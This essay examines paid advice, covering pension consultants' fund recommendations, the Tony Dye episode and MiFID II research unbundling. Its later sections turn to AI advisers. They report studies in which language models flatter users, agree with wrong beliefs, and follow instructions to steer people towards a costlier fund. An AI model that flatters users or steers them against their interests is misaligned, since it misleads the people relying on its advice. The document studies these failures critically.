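Pension fund trustees are often not investment specialists, and British law requires them to get written advice before they invest. A consultant first helps them set objectives, which depend partly on whether the fund has a deficit. It then advises how to divide the money between shares, bonds and other assets, and whether to use index funds or active managers. If the trustees want active managers, the consultant draws up a shortlist and the trustees choose from it. The consultant then monitors the managers and may suggest firing one.

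Pension funds pay consultants a retainer for continuing work, such as monitoring, and separate fees for occasional jobs, such as finding a new manager. This is fee-only advice at a price the client can see. The consultant still has a conflict of interest, because index funds need little monitoring and recommending them leaves less work to charge for. Scandals at some large American pension funds revealed that some consultants also took payments from the managers they recommended.

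Consultants increasingly offer to run a client's whole portfolio, usually for a percentage of the assets. In Britain this service is known as fiduciary management. Institutions had handed over $443 billion this way by 2012, up from $91 billion in 2007. A consultant can advise trustees to delegate and then propose itself for the job.

### Whether recommended managers do better

Jenkinson and colleagues used yearly surveys from 1999 to 2011, in which an average of 29 consultants named the active managers of American shares they recommended. The firms surveyed in 2011 had about 90% of the consulting market. The researchers compared the yearly returns of recommended funds with those of other funds open to the same clients, before fees:

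| | Recommended funds | Other funds |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7.13% | 8.13% |
| Return beyond what the fund's risks explain | 1.14% | 2.00% |
| The same, without each fund's first three years | 0.99% | 1.79% |

These averages are not weighted by fund size, but they count a fund once for each recommendation it received. Both groups look better than they probably were, because managers tend to start reporting after a period of good returns. The last row reduces this problem by dropping each fund's early years, and the recommended funds still perform worse.

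Fund size seems to explain why recommended funds earned less than others. Recommended funds held $4 billion on average, compared with $0.8 billion for the rest, and large funds tend to earn less. When Jenkinson and colleagues adjusted for size, the difference disappeared. Consultants also have a decent reason to favour large funds. Pension funds typically avoid owning more than 10% of any fund, so a client investing $200 million in one fund needs it to hold at least about $2 billion.

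That excuse does not apply to another of the study's results. Funds that gained recommendations did no better over the next year or two than funds that lost them, although consultants had been watching both. *Picking Winners?*, a digest by Sanders (2017), reports that the version of the study published in 2016 also found no evidence that the recommendations add value.

The surveys pool all the consultants' answers, so a few consultants may be good at picking managers. Winners are also hard to find among American shares, because so many professionals study them.

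Recent performance had only a small effect on consultants' recommendations. Moving from the worst past returns to the best added only about half a recommendation for a fund, out of a possible 29 or so. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest for qualities such as capable staff and a consistent philosophy added about six. Better service, including more effective presentations to consultants, added just over one. But the same consultants supplied these ratings, and may have given high marks to managers they had already decided to recommend.

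Clients certainly listen. When a third of consultants start recommending a fund, it grows by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year.

### Hiring winners and firing losers

Pension funds chase returns more than their consultants seem to. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 American pension funds and similar institutions between 1994 and 2003. These institutions hired managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but the managers stopped beating it once hired. In an early draft that LeCompte summarises, newly hired managers of American shares had excess returns of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% after.

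The institutions fired managers for several reasons, including poor returns. Where Goyal and Wahal could match a firing with the hiring that followed, they found that the old manager would have done about as well as the new one. The switch therefore wasted money, since selling one portfolio and buying another has trading costs.

Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, found that institutions were also more likely to hire managers they had personal ties to, and that these ties influenced the choice about as much as past returns did. Connected managers did not earn better returns afterwards. In an earlier version, which covered $1.6 trillion of hiring decisions from 2002 to 2017, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) counted ties to the consultant as well as to the institution. The managers that institutions hired went on to perform significantly worse than those they passed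 over.

Pension funds have committees, shortlists and paid advice, yet these mistakes look much like those of private investors, who also buy investments that have already risen in price and trust people they know.

### What consultants claim, and what clients can check

Consultants advertise that the funds they recommend beat the market. In *Virtual reality?*, Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) tested these claims with unpublished data from consultants and the British regulator and found no evidence that the recommendations added value.

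An earlier version, *Investment Consultants' Claims about Their Own Performance* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018), explains how consultants got such good figures. The consultants compared the funds they recommended with a market index instead of with other funds, included simulated returns and returns from before the recommendation, and left out some funds without explanation. Some also counted only funds that had kept their rating.

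That last practice can make an average record look good. Suppose a consultant recommends ten funds, and five beat the market by 2 percentage points while five trail it by 2. On average, the ten match the market. If the consultant downgrades three of the losers and drops them from the record, the remaining seven beat the market by an average of about 0.9 points.

Clients could not easily check whether consultants' recommendations added value, because consultants did not publish their past recommendations. The University of Oxford's *Shining a bright light into a dark corner* describes an earlier project in which a consultancy shared its data with Jenkinson and Jones, then blocked publication when they found that its recommendations had not added value.

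Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the industry after the FCA referred it in 2017. According to the FCA, consultants were advising on £1.6 trillion of British pension assets. The CMA concluded in December 2018 that competition was not working well. It found that some trustees took little interest in choosing a consultant, and that those who were interested lacked clear information for judging their own consultant or comparing it with others (Ellis, 2019). MoneyAge's *CMA's final report finds schemes must run competitive tender* reports that the CMA was also concerned about the market share of firms of "below average" quality.

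In its *Investment consultants market investigation*, the CMA decided to require consultants to follow minimum standards when reporting the performance of the funds they recommend. It also required trustees to set objectives for their consultant, and to invite competing bids before giving a fiduciary manager more than 20% of their assets. Trustees who had already delegated that much without a tender had to hold one within five years. The rules took effect through an order due by June 2019.

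### Why clients keep paying

Clients often pay consultants separately for manager searches and seem to value them. In a 2011 survey that Jenkinson and colleagues cite, 27% of institutions said their consultant added the most value by finding managers, and the same share named help with dividing money between types of asset. Some trustees may still pay mainly for other services and treat the list of managers as an extra, since how much to hold in shares can easily matter more than who picks them.

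Reassurance probably accounts for some of the demand. In the trust model, an adviser makes risk easier to bear, and trustees have good reason to be anxious because they are responsible for other people's pensions.

More specific evidence suggests that clients want protection from blame. Jenkinson and colleagues report Goyal and Wahal's finding that the institutions most sensitive to bad publicity were the most likely to use consultants. For example, a trustee might want to hire a manager whom no consultant recommends, expecting an extra 0.5% a year on £100 million. The pension fund gains £500,000 a year if the trustee is right, but the trustee gains nothing, and has to explain why they ignored professional advice if they are wrong.

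They also cite Jones and Martinez, who found that institutions follow consultants' recommendations even when these conflict with the institutions' own expectations of fund managers. Professional clients will therefore accept advice that contradicts their own views, at least when having the adviser's name on the decision protects them from blame. But following the recommendations did not get them better managers.

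Cookson and colleagues found that recommended funds strayed less from their market index than other funds did, which is another sign of caution. A fund that stays close to its index has little chance of beating it by much, but it is also unlikely to fall far enough behind to embarrass anyone.

Some clients may have believed the recommendations worked. They had little reason to doubt it when the only published records came from the consultants. It is hard to say how many believed this and how many mainly wanted protection from blame, because both groups would have bought the same advice.

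### A manager who sat out the technology boom

Trustees who hire a manager who disagrees with everyone else have very little protection from blame. In the mid-1990s Tony Dye was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a British firm owned by the Swiss bank UBS, and managed more than £60 billion. From 1995 he argued that shares were too expensive, and by 1996 the firm was moving large sums of clients' money into cash. It also avoided internet shares, according to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008).

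Share prices kept rising for four more years. By 1999 the firm ranked 66th out of 67 British institutional managers for performance and was losing clients quickly. One of them, the Strathclyde Pension Fund, withdrew £750 million, according to Euromoney's *Can UBS revive its funds business?*. A Telegraph obituary quoted in Memex's *Tony Dye RIP* reported that the firm's assets had fallen from £60 billion to less than £35 billion by March 2000, and that clients had missed an estimated £8.5 billion of gains.

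UBS replaced Dye that month. Officially Dye was retiring, but CNNfn's *UBS revamps asset arm* (2000) reports that institutional clients had been seeking compensation for their poor returns. UBS also increasingly feared that investors would leave in large numbers, according to a later account by Khan Phillips.

The market turned within weeks. According to The Independent's *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table*, Phillips & Drew rose from 63rd out of 67 to first in a single quarter and said it had not changed its investment approach. It finished 2000 as the best-performing pension manager in Britain, and UBS told its shareholders that the firm's main fund had beaten the average by more than 10 percentage points that year. Three years after Dye left, UBS had dropped the firm's name and its investment style.

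UBS's American fund manager, Brinson, also thought shares were overvalued, and it lost a £1 billion account from California's public employees. UBS's institutional business, which included both firms, had net withdrawals of 66.6 billion Swiss francs in 2000, mainly from American clients.

Clients paid Phillips & Drew to act on its own judgement, so Dye's candour alone does not explain why they fired him. The firm's reputation kept many existing clients for years after potential ones had lost interest. Euromoney's *Asset management* notes that clients were reluctant to sack the firm because of its long record. An Independent report on 1996 shows that it fell from first to 15th for net new business that year and won only £62 million.

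Dye was also very early. The main British share index was approaching 4,000 in 1995 and did not fall back below that level until 2002. A pension fund that sold all its shares in 1995 would have had to wait about seven years to buy them back for less. After four years without the fall he predicted, trustees in 1999 could reasonably have thought he was wrong.

A warning about a bubble looks like a mistake until prices fall. The Independent notes that Dye had been right about Japanese shares in the 1980s. Even that record did not protect him long enough for his candid warning to be proved right.

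### How fund managers used to pay for research

Fund managers buy advice too, mostly from analysts at banks and brokers, who forecast companies' profits and recommend which shares to buy or sell. Managers traditionally paid for this research through trading commissions.

If a manager buys £10 million of shares for a fund and the broker charges 0.15%, the commission is £15,000. A broker that only carried out the trade might charge £5,000. The other £10,000 pays for research and comes out of the fund, so the fund's investors pay for the research without receiving a bill. The manager has little reason to ask whether the research is worth £10,000, and the broker has a strong incentive to produce plenty of it because research attracts trades.

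The European Union ended this arrangement on 3 January 2018, when MiFID II began requiring brokers to charge separately for research, a change known as unbundling. Managers could then pay for research out of their own profits or charge their clients through an account with an agreed budget. An American settlement in 2003 had dealt with a different conflict, in which analysts praised companies to win business for their banks.

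*The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) reports that most managers announced they would pay for research themselves. This changed their incentives considerably. A firm that manages £1 billion for a 0.5% fee earns £5 million a year. If its research costs £300,000 and investors pay, as they used to, their returns fall by 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to notice. If the firm pays, it loses 6% of its revenue.

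### What happened when research had a price

Evidence on what managers spent is patchy, but Fang and colleagues cite one British broker, Cenkos, whose research commissions fell by 7%. Guo and Mota, in *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, report that brokers' analysts covered companies less widely after the change but produced better research. Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, compared European companies with American ones, which the rule did not affect. The number of analysts following a European company fell by about 10% relative to the American group, or about 15% among companies that previously had at least one analyst.

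The cuts mostly removed research that added little. Lang and colleagues found that companies lost more analysts if they were older, more stable and widely covered, and if analysts could already forecast their profits accurately. Another analyst rarely adds much on such a company. The analysts who stopped covering a company also had less experience and larger forecast errors over their careers, according to City, University of London's *Sell-side analyst coverage of European companies dropped significantly since MiFID II*. Fund managers could apparently tell which analysts were worth paying for, or at least brokers believed they could.

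The studies disagree about small companies. Lang and colleagues found no loss of coverage among them, and Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, found that losses were concentrated among large companies. Fang and colleagues found bigger losses among small ones, and an earlier version of their study counted 334 companies that lost all their analysts. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, because Fang and colleagues adjusted company size for the number of analysts, so a medium-sized company with unusually many analysts could count as small.

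All three studies found that forecasts became more accurate. Fang and colleagues found that analysts who covered the same company before and after the change improved too, so the gain did not come only from the worst analysts leaving. Lang and colleagues found that the remaining analysts followed fewer companies and gave more detailed forecasts. Guo and Mota suggest that stronger competition between analysts was the reason.

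Analysts also issued more "buy" recommendations and made profit forecasts that companies could more easily beat. Lang and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to please company managers, who are a valuable source of information. A forecast can be easier to beat and still be more accurate than before. If a company earns £1.00 a share, a forecast of £0.97 is closer than one of £1.10, and it lets the company report higher profits than forecast.

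Charging directly for research removed one conflict of interest. But analysts now had to please fund managers by being accurate, which gave them a stronger incentive to please company managers as well.

Fund managers kept the parts of research they could not easily get elsewhere. Fang and colleagues cite surveys in which managers rank industry knowledge as analysts' most useful quality, and after 2018 analysts more often added an industry-wide view to their recommendations. Managers also hired more analysts of their own, who became more likely to join companies' conference calls and question executives. Managers still wanted research, but they preferred research that their competitors could not read.

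The smaller market for brokers' research may have harmed other investors. An analyst's report can make a share easier to trade for people who didn't pay for the report, and an individual fund manager has no reason to pay for that benefit. Lang and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Fang and colleagues also found that shares became harder to trade, but cautioned that other events could have caused this. Markets Media's *MiFID II unbundling damaged research and liquidity in London's main market* reports a similar finding from the University of Bath.

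Concerns like these led Britain and the EU to relax their rules, first by exempting research on smaller companies. Since August 2024, British fund managers have again been able to pay for research and trading together if they meet certain conditions, such as setting a research budget. The EU's Listing Act, which became law later that year, gave member states until June 2026 to offer managers the same choice.

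This does not show that managers regretted buying less research, because joint payment lets them pass the cost back to their investors. They may well buy more even if they value it no more than before. Managers who kept paying from their firms' own profits when they could charge clients would be better evidence that the research is worth its price.

### What sophistication changes

Fund managers bought less when they saw a price. Pension trustees, who are also professional clients, had always seen what consultants charge, yet they kept paying for recommendations that no independent study had found to be worth anything. Visible prices and professional knowledge are therefore not enough to make clients careful.

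Fund managers had two further advantages over trustees. They were spending their own firm's profits, whereas trustees spent the pension fund's money and mainly risked their own reputation. Fund managers could also compare an analyst's forecast with a company's actual profits within months. Trustees had to wait years to judge a fund manager, and could not look up what their consultant had recommended to other clients.

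Private investors have only the first of these advantages, since they spend their own money but seldom learn whether the advice was good. Britain's reporting rules for consultants could show how much the second matters. If trustees start to leave consultants whose recommended funds do badly, lack of information was a large part of the problem. If they stay, they are probably paying for someone to share the blame.

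## How far the evidence applies to AI advisers

Private investors can leave a broker and pension trustees can sack a consultant, so both kinds of adviser have a reason to agree with the client. Some writers on AI safety hope that AI models could give the leaders of firms and states unwelcome advice more freely.

### The proposal

An AI model that follows instructions faithfully will follow bad ones too. The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that developers can train AI to obey in this way, but accepts that risks would remain. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion, because AI systems already cause harm by doing exactly what people tell them to do.

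One safeguard would be to improve the instructions by having the AI challenge leaders before they decide. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI models to become close advisers to political leaders and chief executives, and argue that the quality of these leaders' decisions will depend partly on whether the models push back against reckless or ill-informed ideas. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) proposes using AI as a "Chief Skeptic" for military planners and national security leaders. *Designing Artificial Wisdom* suggests that AI coaching for a few critical people could be decisive.

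The most detailed version is Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), which drafts rules for an AI adviser and tests ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on four imaginary requests. In one, the head of a leading AI company asks for help because the safety team has seen worrying behaviour in a new model and wants to pause development, while rivals are apparently not pausing. In Forethought's ideal answer, the adviser suggests options between pausing and continuing, such as a 90-day pause with fixed criteria. The adviser also points out that the company's faith in its own safety culture is self-serving and hard to check, and asks whether the chief executive should decide alone. The models mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and rarely questioned how the company was making the decision. This was a quick test, and Forethought calls its conclusions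 very tentative.

The draft rules leave some room for catering. Under them, the AI should disagree openly but drop a challenge that it expects the user to find frustrating. The leader who is surest of a bad plan would probably be the most frustrated by a challenge. The rules partly allow for this, since the AI should also challenge more when the stakes are higher and consider whether the user would thank it later. But if the user insists, the AI should help anyway, unless the request is harmful enough to refuse.

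### Language models as investment advisers

Early tests of AI investment advice found familiar mistakes. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. They compared the answers with a global share index fund. The models put over 93% of the money allocated to shares into American companies, compared with 59% in the index fund. They also favoured heavily traded shares and recommended funds with higher charges. About half the money went into investments the researchers classed as active, although this category included bonds and money market investments as well as individual shares.

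Winder and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same faults, and these models' portfolios had even more money in popular sectors. Telling ChatGPT that the investor did not want to pay management fees helped only a little.

The imaginary investors expressed no opinion about what to buy, and nobody paid the models a commission, so neither catering to clients nor a conflict of interest explains the advice. The models probably learned the errors from what people write about investing, which makes them most like the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves.

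A newer model, GPT-5.2, gave better advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people who followed it would hold more diversified stock funds, take less risk as they aged and keep larger savings buffers. But *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) found that daily stock recommendations from several models produced undiversified portfolios of large companies, chosen mainly for how much media attention they received. These portfolios did not clearly beat the market after adjusting for investment style.

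The difference may lie mostly in the question. A model that is asked which shares to buy will name some, whereas a candid adviser might first ask why the client wants to pick shares. Choukhmane and colleagues also found that men and women got different advice about how much to hold in stocks. About two-thirds of this gap arose because they wrote different prompts, and the rest because the model responded to the person's gender. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, whose experiment is described below, cite Ross and Lo's *One Size Fits None* (2026) for another weakness, which is that models may rely too much on a client's stated tolerance for risk and too little on other facts about the client.

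Information about a user's preferences can also mislead models that hold up fairly well when the user disagrees with them. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multi-step financial tasks. Performance fell only slightly or modestly when users disputed the right answer, but most models failed when the researchers supplied information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. An assistant that remembers what its user likes would have plenty of such information.

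Hiding people's opinions from the model might help. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave models thousands of analyst reports on companies, some with the analyst's real rating and some with a fake one. They also developed a way to detect human opinions in the text, which encouraged models to judge independently. Some models then predicted returns better than people did. Similarly, the French broker improved its advice when it stopped showing advisers their clients' losses.

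### Clients who cannot tell, and clients who are easily led

Users do not reliably recognise good AI advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) had students and others at a university act as investors and discuss four shares with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model. The participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers scored each ranking's agreement with an expert's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Giving the model the investor's preferences raised the average score from 0.11 to 0.31, but participants rated the model about the same with or without this information on almost everything, including trust.

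Another 31 participants compared an extroverted version of the AI adviser with a conscientious one. The extroverted version spoke more positively and tended to overlook serious drawbacks. Its users agreed less with the expert (0.12 against 0.26) but were more willing to use it again (5.5 out of 7 against 4.9). The difference in willingness is statistically clear, but the difference in agreement is less certain because there were few participants and few shares to rank.

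People also follow AI advice readily, whichever way it points. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For any given contribution x, with a purchase fee β and a final charge α, the investor ends up with an amount proportional to

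(x − β)(1 − α).

Suppose fund A charges $1 a purchase and 2% at the end, and fund B charges $4 and 1%. A is better for anyone who contributes less than $298 each time, and B is better above that, whatever the market does. So each participant had a right choice that did not depend on luck or taste but took some work to find.

A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of right choices by 24 percentage points when the researchers told it to promote the better fund. When they told it to promote the worse one, the share fell by 29 points. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no clear difference. Human advisers paid on commission had a smaller effect in both directions.

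Most of these participants presumably had no attachment to either fund. A leader with a favourite plan is more like the German broker's clients who ignored advice to sell their own picks. But the result makes it less likely that people would dismiss a candid adviser just because it is a machine. It also means that whoever writes the AI's instructions could easily misuse the AI.

### Whether users prefer to be agreed with

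Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of seven model families in which models agreed 64% of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong belief.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o that took either their side or the opposite side. Those who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. Users were about equally likely to call either version objective.

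This comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of candour. The researchers told the disagreeable version to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the facts, whereas a candid adviser would sometimes find that the user was right.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants discussed a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then picked one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the agreeable version. They mostly said that it understood them best, and were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it was objective.

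So nearly half of these users preferred an adviser that did not take their side, which leaves a fairly large market for candour. In a separate three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people assigned to a challenging AI did not drop out noticeably more often than the others. But they were paid to stay, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what customers would do.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions. They measured its behaviour on standard tests and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether to ban single-use plastics.

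| Instructions to the model | Right answers after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a dispute that they were in the right | Discussions after which the user was less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| None | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| Be supportive | 45% | 41% | 7% |
| Agree with the user | 9% | 63% | 10% |

Users trusted the accuracy-first version less than the version with no special instructions, and rated their satisfaction with it at 3.8 out of 5, against 4.4. But 3.8 is still a fairly good score, and Schoar and Sun's participants also lowered their ratings only modestly when an adviser contradicted them. The two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, so a developer would have gained nothing here by adding flattery. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether users disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

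*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a study of 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, provides the best evidence against a strong taste for flattery. The AI leaned towards each user's initial view and flattered them, but on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, because the information in its advice outweighed the flattery. Most experts had expected it to make people's views more extreme. Participants did not prefer a more sycophantic version of the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

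These results may differ because people want different things from different conversations. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want comfort, while someone facing a decision wants to get it right. A leader's plan is often both a decision and a matter of pride. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a registered experiment that could separate the two motives. Participants will answer 30 factual questions and rate AI answers that vary in whether they are correct and whether they agree with the participant's own.

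OpenAI has seen both reactions from its customers. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but soon brought the older model back for paying subscribers because so many people protested.

Users rejected flattery they could see through, but many protested when they lost GPT-4o, a warm and familiar model. The protest is weak evidence that they wanted to be agreed with, because GPT-4o also had a style they liked and knew how to use. The protesters may have been a small minority. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o again, it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

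### What people already pay for

Many people use AI for financial advice, but the usage figures cited here don't show that any of them wanted to hear objections. Half of Americans say they use it this way, according to Choukhmane in an MIT Sloan article. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British private investors in which 54% had used AI for investment information. Bank of America's automated assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million customers by August 2025, although it gives prepared answers and comes free with an account.

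Products that firms or governments buy specifically to criticise their plans are harder to find. Thomson Reuters recommends that executives consult a panel of AI personas designed to disagree, and considers the disagreement the useful part. That is an argument for such a product, but there is little public evidence of sales or renewals.

The lack of a visible market for candid AI advice is only weak evidence against demand, because a separate product may be unnecessary. Anyone with a general AI subscription can ask the AI to find flaws in a plan, and many people probably do. Their payments appear as ordinary subscriptions. Developers could learn more by checking their own records for how often users ask for criticism and whether they come back after getting it. The most convincing evidence would be a customer renewing a contract after the AI had advised against a plan the customer cared about.

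### What changes when the client is a leader

The most obvious difference between a human adviser and an AI is cost. British advisers cannot profitably serve someone with £30,000, whereas another conversation with an AI costs almost nothing. An AI also takes less effort to consult, so someone who thinks a free meeting is not worth the effort might still use a chatbot, even if they remain just as suspicious.

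The low price of AI advice should lead ordinary people to use advice much more. It matters much less for a president or the head of a large company, who could always afford advisers. Their attention is scarce, and even a cheap warning has to compete for it.

Buyers can also choose how an AI adviser behaves and test it before relying on it, which pension trustees could not do with their consultants. A company could give an AI 100 old plans, 50 of them with a serious error added, and then submit the same plans again with a note that the chief executive is confident in them. If the AI finds 40 of the errors the first time and 25 the second, it has left out 15 warnings to cater to the chief executive. A human adviser would guess the purpose of such a test.

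Testing helps buyers who want candour, but other buyers can use the same control to get an adviser that agrees with them. Testing also works best for errors that someone already understands. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, worries that nobody may be able to verify whether an AI's policy advice is wise, and that many developers will advertise truthful AI when buyers cannot tell which developers to believe. This is the fourth explanation for missing candour, applied to software.

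Leaders can consult an AI in private, which removes some of the embarrassment of being wrong and should increase demand for criticism. A minister could test an argument without revealing doubts to a cabinet rival. But some institutional clients pay advisers mainly to share the blame, which a private conversation doesn't allow. If a court or an inquiry could later obtain the conversation, a leader who expects to ignore a warning also has a reason not to ask for one.

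Leaders could be more or less willing to pay for candid advice depending on how soon and how clearly they see the results of their decisions. A company may learn within weeks that a product launch has failed, and in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model honest advisers do better when clients get that kind of feedback. A decision about a war or a new technology may take years to judge, and nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. Tony Dye was right that technology shares would fall, but he lost his job before they did.

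One advantage of AI advisers is that the same model advises many people, so its predictions for all of them can be pooled to measure its accuracy. A leader who checks ten predictions gets an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good adviser from a coin toss. Checking 10,000 independent predictions across all users would reduce the error to about half a point. But those predictions would mostly concern ordinary decisions, so they might be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in a rare crisis.

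Competition should make candour more valuable, because a company that misreads its market loses customers to rivals that read it correctly. Forethought suggests that people who rely on good AI advice may become more successful and gain influence. This pressure probably acts slowly, and a ruler with no serious rivals feels little of it. Competition can also make a warning harder to accept, as with the AI company that fears its rivals will not pause.

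A leader's power over an adviser makes candour less likely. MacAskill and Davidson accept that a determined user can ignore an AI's objections, tell it to behave differently or retrain it. A human adviser whom a leader dismisses can explain why to a journalist or a parliament, but an AI that a leader switches off usually gives no public explanation.

MacAskill and Davidson say that leaders may not bother to switch off AI that encourages people to reflect on their values if it is only slightly annoying. This fits what happens with pensions, where many savers keep whatever fund their employer chose. An adviser that objects by default will therefore reach more people than one they have to turn on. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes both kinds of tool, including an "angel-in-the-pocket" that does nothing until someone calls on it, which the leaders who most need it are unlikely to do.

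The last difference is who bears the loss. An investor who ignores good advice mostly harms their own household, but a leader's mistake can harm millions of other people. Suppose a company's plan has a 20% chance of failing, and failure would cost the company $10 million and everyone else $200 million. Acting on an adviser's warning would halve the risk but delay the plan, at a cost of $2 million to the company. The company would save only $1 million on average, so it ignores the warning, although heeding it would save an average of $21 million in total.

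So what leaders would pay for candid advice can greatly understate its value to society. Better advice also will not always help society. The company in this example is right about its own interests, so an excellent adviser who served only those interests would tell it to go ahead. Forethought therefore wants the AI to also raise important effects on other people, openly and without pretending that they answer the leader's question. Leaders have even less reason to pay for advice about those effects.

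### Who else might pay

If leaders will not pay enough for candid advice, someone else who bears the losses might. A company's board is the most natural candidate, because its job includes questioning the chief executive. It could require an independent AI critique before every large acquisition and control the AI's instructions so that the chief executive could not soften them. A large company could easily afford this. But directors who are close to the chief executive may not want a written list of objections, and others may order one mainly to protect themselves.

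An insurer has a more direct interest in criticism of its clients' plans. If it covers a possible loss of $100 million, and regular AI criticism reduces the chance of that loss from 2% to 1.5% a year, the criticism is worth $500,000 a year to the insurer, which could offer a discount to clients who use the adviser. But this works only for losses that insurers cover. Ordinary liability insurance does not pay for a failed strategy, and nobody insures the public against a bad decision to go to war.

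Legislatures could pay for candid advice on behalf of the public. In one of Forethought's examples, a senator's aide is choosing which health bills to promote, and an AI recommends the ones that could pass but also mentions a pandemic bill with little political appeal. A parliament could buy this kind of advice for all its members and let the opposition use it to examine the government's plans. It would need to protect the budget from anyone the advice embarrassed. Free public advice can also go unused, as Britain's Pension Wise often does.

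Developers are in the best position to supply candour, because they can build it into a product that people already buy for other reasons. Leaders would then get some criticism without choosing to pay for it. The cost to the developer is the revenue from customers who leave. A company with 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month earns $2.4 billion a year, and would lose $24 million of that if candour drove away 1% of subscribers. The loss would be smaller if the AI raised strong objections only to unusually important decisions.

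MacAskill and Davidson argue that developers have this kind of freedom, because a few companies dominate the market and customers rarely switch over small irritations. But they concede that competition might push developers towards sycophancy. The evidence from users suggests the pressure is moderate, at least at the current level of flattery. Developers also have their own conflicts of interest. Goldhaber points out that many would have a strong incentive to play down the risk of an AI catastrophe, so they are the wrong people to write the instructions on that subject.

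Philanthropists could pay for things no customer has reason to buy, such as training data. AI Impacts' *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* discusses collecting answers from people with good judgement, especially to questions where the model's predictions of their answers are least certain. Donors could also fund undercover tests of AI advisers and publish the results. These tests would be much cheaper than sending trained people to meetings, because a program can hold hundreds of conversations with an AI in an afternoon and vary one belief at a time. Published scores would help buyers who want candour to find it, but donors cannot make leaders read the advice.
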